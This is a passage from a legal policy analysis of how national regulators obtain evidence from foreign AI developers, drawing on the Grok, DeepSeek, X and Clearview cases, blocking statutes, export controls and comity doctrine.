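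Canada's Privacy Commissioner took longer but learned more. On 15 January he opened investigations into X Corp. and xAI under PIPEDA, the federal privacy law for businesses, which covers companies abroad that have a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) bases this connection mainly on the companies' business with Canadians. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million. The report also cites an earlier judgment that a website doesn't need a physical presence in the country. X Corp. has a Canadian affiliate, but the reasoning would hold without it.

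The companies answered in writing, and the Commissioner examined their privacy impact assessments, in which a company considers a product's risks to people's privacy. X Corp. had assessed an earlier image model but did not add Grok Imagine, the model behind the scandal, to its assessment until March 2026. xAI had considered that people might misuse Grok for sexual exploitation, and had rated the occasional sexualised deepfake as a "low" risk. The regulator in A wants very similar information about the agent, namely what the developer thought, before releasing it, could go wrong.

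The companies gave much weaker answers when the Commissioner asked how many harmful or non-consensual deepfakes Grok had generated, of adults and of children. X Corp. replied that it had removed 126 posts after reports from Canadian users. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a figure for its separate app. X Corp. also said its new safeguards had cut violations by about half, but the Commissioner could not determine the original total.

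On 11 June 2026 the Commissioner found that both companies had broken the law, because nobody had obtained the consent of the people in the pictures and the purpose was inappropriate even with consent. The companies disagreed and rejected his main recommendation, which was to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. They accepted his other recommendations, including annual audits by an outside firm, and offered quarterly reports with statistics.

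Canada's Privacy Commissioner can require evidence during an investigation but cannot order a company to act on his findings, according to his office's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The regular reports that the companies promised could tell him more over time than a single answer given under threat of a fine, provided the companies keep sending them. If they stop, he would have to go to the Federal Court. Bill C-36, which the Canadian government introduced four days after the findings, would let the regulator issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to C$10 million, according to Fasken (2026).

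Mondaq's *Canada’s OpenAI Findings* (2026) describes a joint investigation of ChatGPT by Canadian federal and provincial regulators, which began with a complaint in 2023 and ended in May 2026. They found that OpenAI had trained its models on personal information without valid consent, but the models they examined, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were by then several generations old.

### Laws written for AI developers

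A privacy regulator has to frame its questions around personal data. That was easy enough with DeepSeek and Grok, but it would be awkward in the agent's case because corrupted order records are mostly not about people. South Korea, California and New York have passed laws that deal with AI developers more directly.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign company with no address in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if its annual revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $700 million), its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won, or it averages a million Korean users a day. The representative gives the Ministry of Science and ICT the results of the safety measures that the Act requires for the largest models. If the representative breaks the Act, the law treats the developer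 as having done so.

When the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and records, and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. For a developer with only a representative in Seoul, an inspection wouldn't reach much beyond the representative's own files. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a tiny sum for a frontier developer, and the government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year. For now, Korea's privacy law is the more serious threat because its fines can depend on a company's turnover.

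California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes standing reporting duties on AI developers. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

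New York's RAISE Act is similar, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has already opened registration for the developers it covers, so the state should know whom to contact.

Lawmakers in both states mostly had American companies in mind, but neither law exempts foreign ones. SB 53 defines a developer by what it trains, regardless of where. New York's Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A Chinese company that sells access to a large enough model in Los Angeles and New York would therefore have to comply with both laws.

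Many Chinese developers may fall below the thresholds. DeepSeek said it spent $5.6 million on training, which would buy far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba is more likely to meet the revenue threshold, because California counts the revenue of the whole group.

If such a company qualified but sent California nothing, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that it had sufficient ties to the state. That is fairly easy if the company has paying customers there, but much harder if it has only published the model's weights and American firms run the model themselves. The attorney general would then have to serve the papers in China, which does not accept service by post. The Hague Service Convention, a treaty for civil and commercial cases, offers a slower route through the Chinese government, which can refuse if it thinks service would infringe China's sovereignty or security.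 Even if California won, it could probably collect a penalty only from the company's assets in the United States. If a developer in Hangzhou had very few assets there, California would be in about as weak a position as Ofcom is with 4chan.

When a developer does comply, the standing duty has a clear advantage, because the state learns of incidents it would not have known to ask about. But SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Harm involving a few firms' order books would fall far below that threshold, so if A copied this law, its regulator would still have no right to the logs.

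### Britain without a frontier AI law

The UK government tests more frontier models than almost any other, but no statute lets it require those tests. In 2024 it promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Caputo and colleagues wrote their proposal for that bill in December 2024, after a meeting of experts in Oxford. Their proposal would cover foreign companies and rely on assurances from foreign regulators.

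They also proposed that Britain offer free evaluations and safety certificates to developers who publish their weights, in the hope that these developers would submit to its rules in return. Such developers may not need anything from a regulator. The offer makes sense for a small developer that wants to reassure its customers, but a company like DeepSeek, which reached the top of the American app store without a certificate, might not be interested.

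The bigger difficulty is that the proposal's assurances depend on a credible regulator in the developer's home country that has examined the model and can vouch for it. The proposal acknowledged that no state could create such a system alone. Two years later, the United States still has no federal regulator with the power to do this. California's Office of Emergency Services will collect incident reports, but from 2027 it will publish them only in anonymous, aggregated form, so a British official couldn't use them to learn about a particular model. The EU's AI Office is now the most plausible source of assurances, and Britain might end up relying on it for information about companies in San Francisco.

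The British government put the bill off in 2025. If a company stopped letting the AI Security Institute test its models, officials would need to find another law that applied. When Grok's images spread in January 2026, Ofcom could investigate X because the Online Safety Act covers social networks. Ofcom has no comparable power to ask a developer what its agent did to a customer's order book. In the hypothetical case, a British regulator would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, or on data protection law if the records included personal data.

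### Cases and outcomes

| State and developer | Legal power | What the regulator wanted | What it received | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, DeepSeek (2025) | GDPR | Data collected, legal basis, training data, storage in China | A denial that EU law applied | Order to stop processing Italian users' data, still in force a year later |
| South Korea, DeepSeek (2025) | Personal Information Protection Act | Data practices and transfers abroad | Documents, explanations and a local representative | Downloads paused for ten weeks, then resumed after changes |
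| Australia, Character.AI (2025–26) | Online Safety Act 2021 | Safety staff, models, filters and age checks | Detailed answers, which eSafety did not verify | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s |
| Australia, Chai (2025–26) | Same | Same | Answers, with error rates only as high, medium or low | No free access in Australia |
| Australia, Nomi (2025–26) | Same | Same | Answers, including that it had no dedicated safety staff | New instructions to its chatbots and a promise of better age checks |
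| Australia, Chub AI (2025–26) | Same | Same | Answers, although it had already left the market | None beyond the block it had imposed before the notice |
| Malaysia, X and xAI (2026) | Communications and Multimedia Act | Safeguards against sexualised images | Replies relying mainly on user reports | Grok blocked for about two weeks |
| Indonesia, X and xAI (2026) | Rules on private online services | Same | Promises of further safeguards | Grok blocked for about three weeks |
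| Canada, X and xAI (2026) | PIPEDA | Risk assessments, safeguards and numbers of deepfakes | Assessments and explanations, but few usable numbers | Finding of violation; companies refused to suspend the tool but agreed to audits and reports |

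## What happens when the developer's home state objects?

X Corp. and xAI answered Canada's Privacy Commissioner, but X refused French prosecutors, and the US government took X's side. A home government that objects to a foreign inquiry can decline to help, pressure the requesting state, or forbid the company to answer. The United States has mostly done the first two, while China and France have laws that do the third.

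### The French investigation of X and Grok

On 12 January 2025, Paris prosecutors received two complaints about X's recommendation algorithm, which determines what posts users see. One came from Eric Bothorel, a member of parliament, who suspected bias and personal interference by Elon Musk. The other came from a cybersecurity director in the French public administration, according to *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026).

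On 19 July the prosecutors sent a judicial request for the algorithm directly to X, although this was a criminal case. They offered a secure channel and promised that only investigators would see the material. Two days later X announced that it had refused, "as we have a legal right to do", and called the investigation politically motivated. According to ThePrint's *X says it won’t cooperate with ‘politically motivated’ French probe*, X said the prosecutors also wanted real-time data on users' posts, but the prosecutors said they wanted only the algorithm.

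X also complained that the prosecutors planned to have its data analysed by two researchers it considered hostile. One of them replied that he had nothing to do with the case. The EU's rules on testing AI models let a developer object to an expert it considers biased. A similar rule in Paris would have removed at least this excuse.

The investigation then spread to xAI's chatbot, Grok, which wrote in French in November 2025 that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok later posted a correction. In January 2026 the prosecutors extended the investigation to the sexualised images that had led Indonesia and Malaysia to block Grok. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk’s X* (2026) also lists among the prosecutors' complaints X's failure to supply basic subscriber details in several hate speech cases, and an 81.4 percent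 fall in its reports of child abuse material linked to France between June and October 2025.

On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris office with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) announced that it had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, and had summoned several employees as witnesses. Someone who attends a voluntary interview may stay silent or leave, but investigators record whatever they say.

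### Three requests to Washington

France also used the treaty channel, asking the United States for help three times in 2026, including with serving summonses on X executives (*Les États-Unis font savoir à la France qu'ils ne soutiennent pas*, 2026). In March, French prosecutors gave American officials a reason to open their own case by telling the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that someone might have staged the deepfake scandal to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing (Petrequin, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*, 2026).

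The Justice Department's Office of International Affairs refused to help France in a letter dated 17 April, three days before the interviews. The Wall Street Journal reported the refusal the next day. In passages quoted in Reuters' *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X*, the Office objected that France was using criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment, and accused it of trying to entangle the United States in a "politically charged criminal proceeding" against a social media business. An xAI official thanked the department.

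The Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter. They answered the charge that the case was political by citing the separation of powers and the independence of the judiciary (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). That defence is stronger for a French judge than for a French prosecutor, who works in a hierarchy under the justice minister, though since 2013 the minister may not give instructions in individual cases. The prosecutors also argued that X has to obey French law in France because it operates there.

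The American objection applies to part of the case. US law protects most of what a platform chooses to recommend, and even Holocaust denial. But it does not protect images of child abuse, and since 2025 publishing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent has been a federal crime. The department could have offered help with those offences alone. Under American MLATs, the two governments are generally supposed to discuss conditional help before either refuses. It would have been hard to limit an interview with Musk to those offences, but easier to limit a request for records.

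France could not appeal. The same Office had executed dozens of French requests in the hunt for Mohamed Amra, so neither poor paperwork nor a general distrust of French courts can explain the refusal. It came less than four months after the earliest of the year's requests, which is quick for mutual legal assistance.

A treaty channel that depends on consent is therefore least reliable when the requested government has strong views about the company or the subject. This should worry prosecutors who may need evidence from a frontier AI developer, since governments increasingly regard these companies as national assets. A would probably still get help with the planted invoice, because the developer is a witness in that case and the US government has no reason to object. A would have more difficulty getting help if it suspected the managers.

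The refusal didn't forbid X to answer. The US government declined to compel anyone, and Musk remained free to fly to Paris.

### What France has done since

Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared on 20 April. The prosecutors told Agence France-Presse that they had "taken note" of their absence, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026).

On 6 May prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which puts independent investigating judges in charge and so helps France answer the accusation that the case is political. In a statement the next day, the Paris prosecutor's office (2026) listed nine groups of offences. It had added unlawful collection of personal data, poor data security and violation of the secrecy of correspondence to the earlier suspicions. It asked the judges to place X.AI Holdings, X Corp., xAI, Musk and Yaccarino under formal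 investigation, the French equivalent of preliminary charges. The judges can summon them for this purpose. If they don't come, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

In September, AFP's *Face à l'explosion de la criminalité en ligne, une "cybercombattante" au tribunal* (2026) still reported only that the lead prosecutor, Johanna Brousse, had requested a warrant for Musk. A warrant would not bring him to Paris from Texas, but it could make visits to much of Europe risky for him.

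In 2024 Brousse ordered the arrest of Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging app Telegram, after he landed in Paris. Two days into his detention, she recalls, a police unit told her that Telegram had just answered two important requests in sexual abuse cases. The police called this a coincidence, though probably not very seriously. This kind of pressure would be harder to apply to Musk, who, unlike Durov, is not a French citizen and is unlikely to visit France.

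Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, argues that the criminal case hardly matters because the EU can still fine X under the Digital Services Act. Uren is right that X still faces pressure, but a fine for poor transparency would not give prosecutors the algorithm or bring Musk before a judge. After more than a year, a direct demand and a treaty request had both failed against the same group of companies. The search was the only coercive step that worked, and it worked because X had an office in Paris.

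### American measures against foreign regulators

Declining to help costs the United States nothing. It has also gone further and started to act against the regulators themselves.

In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs and other measures against countries whose taxes and regulations burden American technology companies. In August the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned a group of these companies that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign laws might break American consumer protection law. In December the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They included Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner most closely associated with the Digital Services Act, and the head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later estimated how many sexualised images Grok had made.

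In its newest measure, the US Justice Department is seeking to argue in a European court. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for deceptive blue checkmarks and partly for denying data to researchers. X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and on 24 September 2026 the department applied to join the case on their side (US Department of Justice, *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp*, 2026).

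The department objects that the Commission pursued American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X has an Irish company that deals with European users, so the objection is really about the people and companies behind that company. The Commission treated everything Musk controls as one economic unit, held him liable too, and based the fine on the unit's worldwide turnover. The department replies that the law should not normally look behind a company to its shareholders, or reach businesses unrelated to the service.

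That argument is serious, and it matters to companies other than X. The doctrine of the single undertaking lets regulators reach a foreign parent through a small local subsidiary, as the British competition authority did with BMW. If the General Court narrowed the doctrine for digital services, lawyers for AI developers would soon cite the judgment against fines under the AI Act. The judgment would help them less against a request for information, because the Act places its duties directly on the foreign company that provides the model.

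The Commission answered that the EU has a "sovereign right" to make laws protecting its citizens, and that it had a solid case (Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). By applying to be heard in Luxembourg, the United States is treating the EU's court as the place to decide how far the EU's power extends. 4chan instead sued its regulator in Washington, without success.

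None of these measures forbids a developer to answer a foreign AI regulator. The Federal Trade Commission's warning comes closest, but it concerns the privacy and speech of Americans, and the logs of an agent that worked for firms in A contain little of either. The American measures can still make A's government question whether obtaining a few order books is worth the risk of a tariff.

### What a Chinese developer may send

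A developer in Hangzhou may need the Chinese government's permission before it replies to a foreign request for information. The permission it needs depends on who is asking and where the information is.

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. The ban applies however sensitive the data is, so it covers records of a corrupted order book as well as those of a weapons test.

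An AI regulator that demands logs to check whether a developer broke the rules probably counts as a law enforcement body. Although the English phrase suggests police, the Chinese term, *zhifa*, is also the ordinary word for administrative agencies inspecting businesses and imposing fines. The term probably doesn't cover a research institute that invites a developer to share its test methods.

The location of the data matters just as much. If the developer keeps the agent's logs on a server in Singapore, Article 36 does not by its terms apply to them. A newly written explanation is harder to classify because the engineer's knowledge is not stored data, but the explanation will usually draw on stored documents.

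The fine for breaking Article 36 is up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000), or 5 million if the consequences are serious. In serious cases the authorities can also close the business, which is a bigger threat than the fine. The Personal Information Protection Law has a similar ban on handing over personal data stored in China, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual turnover. Users' conversations would often fall under both laws.

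Article 36 provides for approval but sets no deadline for it. A Chinese developer given three weeks to answer a foreign regulator may therefore need officials in Beijing to act within that time. The rule does not make cooperation impossible, since DeepSeek gave documents to South Korea's privacy regulator in 2025. The company may have had approval, or it may have sent only documents it thought the law didn't cover.

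Article 4 of China's International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 bars anyone in China from giving a foreign country evidence or other assistance covered by the law without official consent. The law deals only with criminal cases, so it doesn't cover a supervisory request from A's AI regulator. But the ban isn't limited to data stored in China, so a developer that moved its logs to Singapore would still need consent before its staff in Hangzhou could send them to a foreign prosecutor.

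A regulator can bring its inquiry under this law without meaning to. If the regulator can refer cases for prosecution, or has already told the police, the developer could reasonably fear that its answers will end up in a criminal file. This gives A's regulator another reason to keep its inquiry separate from any police investigation and to state in its letter how it will use the answers.

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added a more political instrument, Decree 835, which targets foreign claims of jurisdiction that China considers improper. The decree provides for a list of malicious entities and for prohibition orders, which forbid compliance with a particular foreign measure. Officials must choose the target of a prohibition order, whereas Article 36 applies to every request that meets its terms, even if no official knows about the request.

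An AI regulator's request could be one. A month after the decree, the Ministry of Justice banned helping with the Nuctech inquiry, which was not criminal, so A's request could be blocked even if it involved no criminal charges. Officials in Beijing would be more likely to act if A asked for model weights or tried to reach the parent company through a subsidiary than if it politely asked for a page of explanations.

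A prohibition order removes any doubt about what Chinese law requires, and the developer can show it to A's court as proof. A's government is unlikely to care whether China puts it on the list of malicious entities, but a testing company that the regulator has hired might care a great deal if it also has customers in Shanghai. A regulator that plans to have outside experts examine a Chinese model should first ask them whether being listed would hurt their business.

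### The French blocking statute

France has had a similar law since 1968, and OVH relied on it in Canada. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, the statute forbids anyone to request or communicate economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical documents meant as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings. Because the ban extends to administrative proceedings, it applies to a regulator's inquiry that no criminal treaty would cover. Suppose the developer were Mistral, the French company, and A were outside the EU. The logs and the pre-release tests would both be technical documents under the statute.

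The maximum penalty for an individual is six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. In the one well-known conviction, France's highest criminal court upheld a €10,000 fine in 2007 against a lawyer who had sought information informally for American litigation. Foreign judges have often concluded from this that a French company runs little risk by answering.

The French government tried to make the statute more credible in 2022. A company that receives a foreign request now has to report it to an economic security office in the finance ministry, which has a month to say whether the statute applies. Mistral could send that opinion to A's regulator. The procedure also lets French officials propose another way for A to get the information, which makes it more useful to A than a plain refusal. The statute wouldn't affect requests from the EU's AI Office, whose powers come from EU law that also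 binds France.

### Could export controls keep foreign testers out?

Export controls are meant to stop technology from reaching foreign rivals, but a regulator abroad is a foreign recipient too. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's models. Whether a control of this kind shuts out the European Commission or A's regulator depends on what it counts as an export, and the answer differs for each form of access:

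- Sending a copy of the weights abroad is the clearest case. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 requiring licences for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, and the Trump administration announced a few months later that it would withdraw it. Any control on a model is likely to cover this.
- Letting foreign testers examine the model on the developer's own computers is less safe than it looks. Under the general American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner can count as an export even if it happens in California. Testers who inspect a model's internal workings could therefore need a licence, although they take nothing home.
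- Asking the model questions over the internet normally needs no licence. The Commerce Department has long treated remote use of software as different from exporting the software. A control would have to restrict foreign use expressly to prevent this.
- Incident logs and written answers are mostly outside these rules, unless they reveal controlled technical details.

Ordinary controls on weights would therefore not stop A's regulator from investigating the agent, and the Commission could still run most behavioural tests. But they could block the deeper access to weights and internal states that the Commission claimed in its July regulation. A control on foreign use would hamper both the regulator and the Commission far more, but it would also cut off the developer's paying customers abroad, giving the company a strong reason to oppose it.

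American officials can impose or change a licence requirement by writing to a single company, without publishing a rule. When a developer refuses access, a foreign regulator should therefore ask which restriction is in force and whether the developer has applied for a licence. The general rules have an exception for official use by agencies of certain cooperating governments. Britain's AI Security Institute would fit this exception better than the European Commission, which does not belong to a national government. But American officials can withdraw such exceptions, so the United States can ultimately decide whether foreign testers examine the internals of an American model.

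### How a judge would weigh B's objection

Suppose A's regulator demands the logs, the test results and a staff explanation, and B's government tells the developer not to send them. The regulator fines the developer, which appeals to a court in A. If A's statute leaves the judge any discretion, the judge can weigh B's interests under the doctrine of comity. American courts have developed this analysis the most, so suppose A's judge follows their approach.

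The judge would first ask whether B's law really forbids an answer, because B's disapproval isn't enough. X could not have told a French court that American law prevented it from answering, because the Justice Department had only declined to help. If B's government says its law forbids disclosure, the judge should take that seriously but need not accept it. The US Supreme Court said so in 2018, in a case about Chinese makers of vitamin C whose government had supported their account of Chinese law.

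The judge would then look for a way to satisfy both states, considering whether the developer has asked B for permission, whether there are copies of the logs outside B, whether the firms in A could consent to disclosure, and whether the developer could black out the sensitive parts. A developer would weaken its case if it refused on the first day and never applied for approval.

If a conflict remains, the judge would apply the factors from the Aérospatiale case to each demand separately. The demand for the logs would be relatively easy to justify, because their location in B counts only a little in the developer's favour. B has a real security interest in keeping secret any test results that explain how to carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Compelling the engineer would be the hardest demand to justify.

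The developer will also argue that A should ask B's government for the logs instead. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit considered this argument from three Chinese banks that had refused American subpoenas in an investigation into North Korean money. The United States had a treaty with China on criminal assistance, but the court accepted that a request would probably be futile, given how China had handled earlier ones. It upheld fines of $50,000 a day on the banks. A's regulator has a stronger case than the United States did, because it has no treaty to use. Its case would be weaker if B offered to collect the logs itself and send them by a fixed date. The judge should probably accept such an offer and return to the fine if B misses the date.

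The judge also has to compare the two states' interests: A's in protecting its firms, and B's in its sovereignty and its secrets. This is the least satisfactory part, because the interests have no common measure and the judge works for one of the two states. American judges consider whether the foreign state actually punishes people who disobey its law, which is why the French statute has carried so little weight with them. A Chinese prohibition order addressed to the specific demand in dispute would be much harder to dismiss.

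The home state's objection may not excuse a company from disclosing information. In a 1992 case a federal appeals court in California upheld fines of $10,000 a day on a Chinese company that refused to disclose its assets to a creditor, even though the Chinese authorities had told it that the information was a state secret. The court thought the company had brought much of the hardship on itself by not paying what it owed.

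The judge would probably uphold the demand for the logs on these facts. The test results should be available either with the dangerous details removed or, if B allows it, for supervised inspection in B. The judge should accept a written explanation from the company and drop the summons to the engineer.

A developer's good faith matters more in setting the fine than in deciding whether to order disclosure. In 1958 the US Supreme Court held that a lower court could order a Swiss company to produce bank records even though producing them was a crime under Swiss law. But it also held that throwing out the company's lawsuit for failing to produce them was too severe, because the company had made real efforts to get permission. A developer that applied to B for approval, sent what it could and explained why it withheld the rest deserves a much smaller fine than one that used its government's objection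 as an excuse.

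## What makes a developer comply or refuse?

A judge in A may uphold the demand for the logs, but the developer in B still has to decide whether to obey. A simple model helps to explain its choice. The developer answers a direct demand if

D + H < (p × F) + (q × M) + R

The left side is the cost of answering, and the right side is the cost of refusing.

- D is the cost of disclosure. It includes the time of lawyers and engineers, the risk that secrets leak, and any liability that the documents reveal.
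- H is the expected penalty at home for answering, usually under a blocking statute.
- F is the fine the company expects for refusing, which is usually well below the legal maximum. The chance that the regulator imposes it, defends it in court and collects it is p.
- M is the profit the company would lose if the regulator shut it out of the market, and q is the chance of that.
- R covers other losses, such as customers who stop trusting the company and closer scrutiny from regulators.

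Few companies could put reliable numbers on any of this. The model also leaves out managers who obey the law because it is the law, and those who refuse on principle. But it helps explain why some companies give a foreign regulator the documents it requests and others refuse.

### The same letter to two companies

Suppose the European Commission sends the same request for information to two invented developers, Alder and Birch, after an incident with an AI agent. The AI Act caps the fine for ignoring it at 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Alder has a turnover of €40 billion and makes €2 billion a year in profit on its European sales. Its maximum fine is €1.2 billion, but it expects to be fined about €300 million if it ignores the request. Birch publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. It has a turnover of €100 million, none of it from Europe,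 and owns nothing in the EU. Its maximum fine is €15 million.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of disclosure (D) | €30 million | €400,000 |
| Penalty at home (H) | None | None |
| Expected fine (p × F) | 50% of €300 million = €150 million | 1% of €15 million = €150,000 |
| Expected loss of market (q × M) | 2% of €2 billion = €40 million | None |
| Other losses (R) | €10 million | €50,000 |
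| Total cost of refusing | €200 million | €200,000 |
| Decision | Answers | Refuses |

Alder would answer even if it were sure the Commission could never collect the fine, because the risk to its European business already outweighs the harm from disclosure. Birch would refuse even if the maximum fine doubled. The Commission could order Birch to withdraw the model, but that wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded, from which Birch earns nothing.

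The decision also depends on what the regulator asks for. If the Commission wanted a copy of Alder's weights, Alder might value the risk of a leak at billions and refuse.

If both companies' home state passed a blocking statute with a €1 million fine for answering, Alder would still answer, because the fine would be a small extra expense. But if the authorities could also close its business at home, and Alder saw a 5 percent chance of losing €5 billion that way, the expected cost of answering would be €281 million and Alder would refuse. Birch would refuse with or without the statute, but could cite it as a more respectable reason.

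Permission from the home government brings H back to zero, and even an unsuccessful request may reduce F, so Alder should ask before deciding.

A home government can quickly increase a developer's legal risk for obeying a foreign demand. China's Decree 835 on foreign jurisdiction took effect on publication, and the Commerce Ministry followed it with a blocking order, according to Reed Smith. China Justice Observer's *China Promulgates Regulations to Systematize Framework Against Foreign Extraterritorial Overreach* (2026) adds that the decree provides for civil remedies. A Chinese developer that obeyed a foreign demand might therefore face private lawsuits at home as well as action by officials.

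Like Birch, the developer in country B has little to fear from the fine because it has almost no property in A, but it could lose its customers there. If those customers bring in €2 million a year in profit, and the developer sees a one-in-four chance that the regulator will suspend the agent, refusing has an expected cost of €500,000. That is much more than the cost of copying some logs, but it may be less than the cost of handing over test results that help the damaged firms sue.

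### Why courts won't collect another state's fine

To collect a penalty from a company with no local property, a regulator would need help from a court in the company's home country, but courts almost everywhere refuse to enforce foreign penalties.

The standard American authority is *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), in which the U.S. Supreme Court repeated Chief Justice Marshall's maxim that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Huntington had lent money to a New York company whose director, Attrill, had sworn falsely that investors had paid in all its capital. New York law made such a director liable for the company's debts. Huntington won his case in New York and tried to collect in Maryland, where the highest court refused because it considered the liability a penalty. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a law is penal in this sense if it punishes a wrong to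 the public, whereas this one compensated a creditor.

The opinion also describes an earlier case in which Wisconsin had penalised an out-of-state insurer for doing business there without filing a full statement of its property and business. The Supreme Court had declined to help Wisconsin collect, because no private person had been injured and the whole penalty would go to the state. An AI regulator's fine on a developer that ignores a request for information looks much the same.

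The court asked to collect a fine decides whether it is penal. A's regulator therefore can't avoid that classification by calling the fine civil or administrative, though the label may help it in A's own courts.

English law has a similar rule, which covers a foreign state's penal, tax and "other public law". In the UK Supreme Court's *Skatteforvaltningen v Solo Capital Partners LLP* (2023), Lord Lloyd-Jones explained the rule as a matter of sovereignty, because a state that collects its taxes through another country's courts is extending its power into that country. The same limit on enforcement jurisdiction keeps A's inspectors out of B. States can agree to exceptions by treaty, and have done so extensively for tax debts.

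The rule doesn't stop a foreign government from bringing a claim that a private party could bring. The British judges allowed Denmark's tax authority to sue for about £1.44 billion that it said fraudsters had obtained as tax refunds, because it was suing as the victim of fraud.

In the United States, the laws of 38 states and the District of Columbia presume that foreign money judgments should be recognised, but exclude fines, penalties and taxes, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign Judgments*. The regulator in A therefore can't use these laws to collect a fine, but the damaged firms could sue the developer for their losses. If they won, an American court would normally enforce the judgment, provided that the court in A had jurisdiction by American standards. The developer may therefore have more to fear from its customers than from the regulator, unless the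 customers agreed to arbitration when they bought the agent, because American courts may decline to recognise a judgment that ignores such an agreement.

Some American legislators want more protection from foreign regulators. A Wyoming bill, the GRANITE Act, would bar the state's courts from enforcing foreign judgments against constitutionally protected speech and let people sue the foreign officials and governments responsible. It failed in the state House on 3 March 2026, according to LegiList's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026), but the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming GRANITE Act* (2026) is a working draft for the 2027 session.

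The first part would change little, since American courts already refuse to collect foreign fines. *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that sees promise in the bill, concedes that the bill wouldn't stop a regulator from fining platforms that operate abroad. The second part would probably run into the immunity that protected Ofcom from 4chan's lawsuit, because federal law decides when people can sue a foreign state. A request for an agent's logs also has little to do with speech.

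### The unpaid fines of Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is an example of a developer for which p and M are both close to zero. It collects photographs from the internet and sells searches of its database, mostly to police. According to Fortune (2024), Clearview's chief executive argued in 2022 that EU privacy law didn't apply to the company, which had neither customers nor a place of business in France.

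France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Clearview €20 million and ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete the data it already had. The decision (CNIL, 2022) records that the authority summoned Clearview by signed-for letter, but that nobody represented the company at the hearing. Clearview had two months to show that it had complied with the order, but sent nothing. In April 2023 the CNIL added a penalty of €5.2 million, according to *Facial recognition* (2023), published by the EDPB, the board that brings together Europe's data protection authorities. This penalty was for ignoring the order, although Fortune reported that it was for not paying the first fine.

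The Dutch authority then fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024. The violations listed in the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* include failing to appoint a representative in the EU and failing to answer two people who asked for their data. Clearview told Tech Monitor that the decision was "unlawful, devoid of due process" and "unenforceable". It didn't lodge an objection, so it lost the right to appeal.

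Fines against Clearview in the EU, including those from Greece and Italy, total roughly €100 million, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. Noyb says Clearview has paid none of it, The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reported. Noyb opposes the company, but its claim fits Clearview's view that the decisions are unenforceable.

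Clearview took the British fine more seriously and appealed. The Information Commissioner had fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but the Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling on 6 October 2025.

British data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. According to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no person is watching. A company is also covered if its work relates to monitoring by its customers. The judges rejected the argument that serving foreign police put Clearview outside the law. The ruling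 might worry AI developers because what a customer does with a product can bring the supplier under British law.

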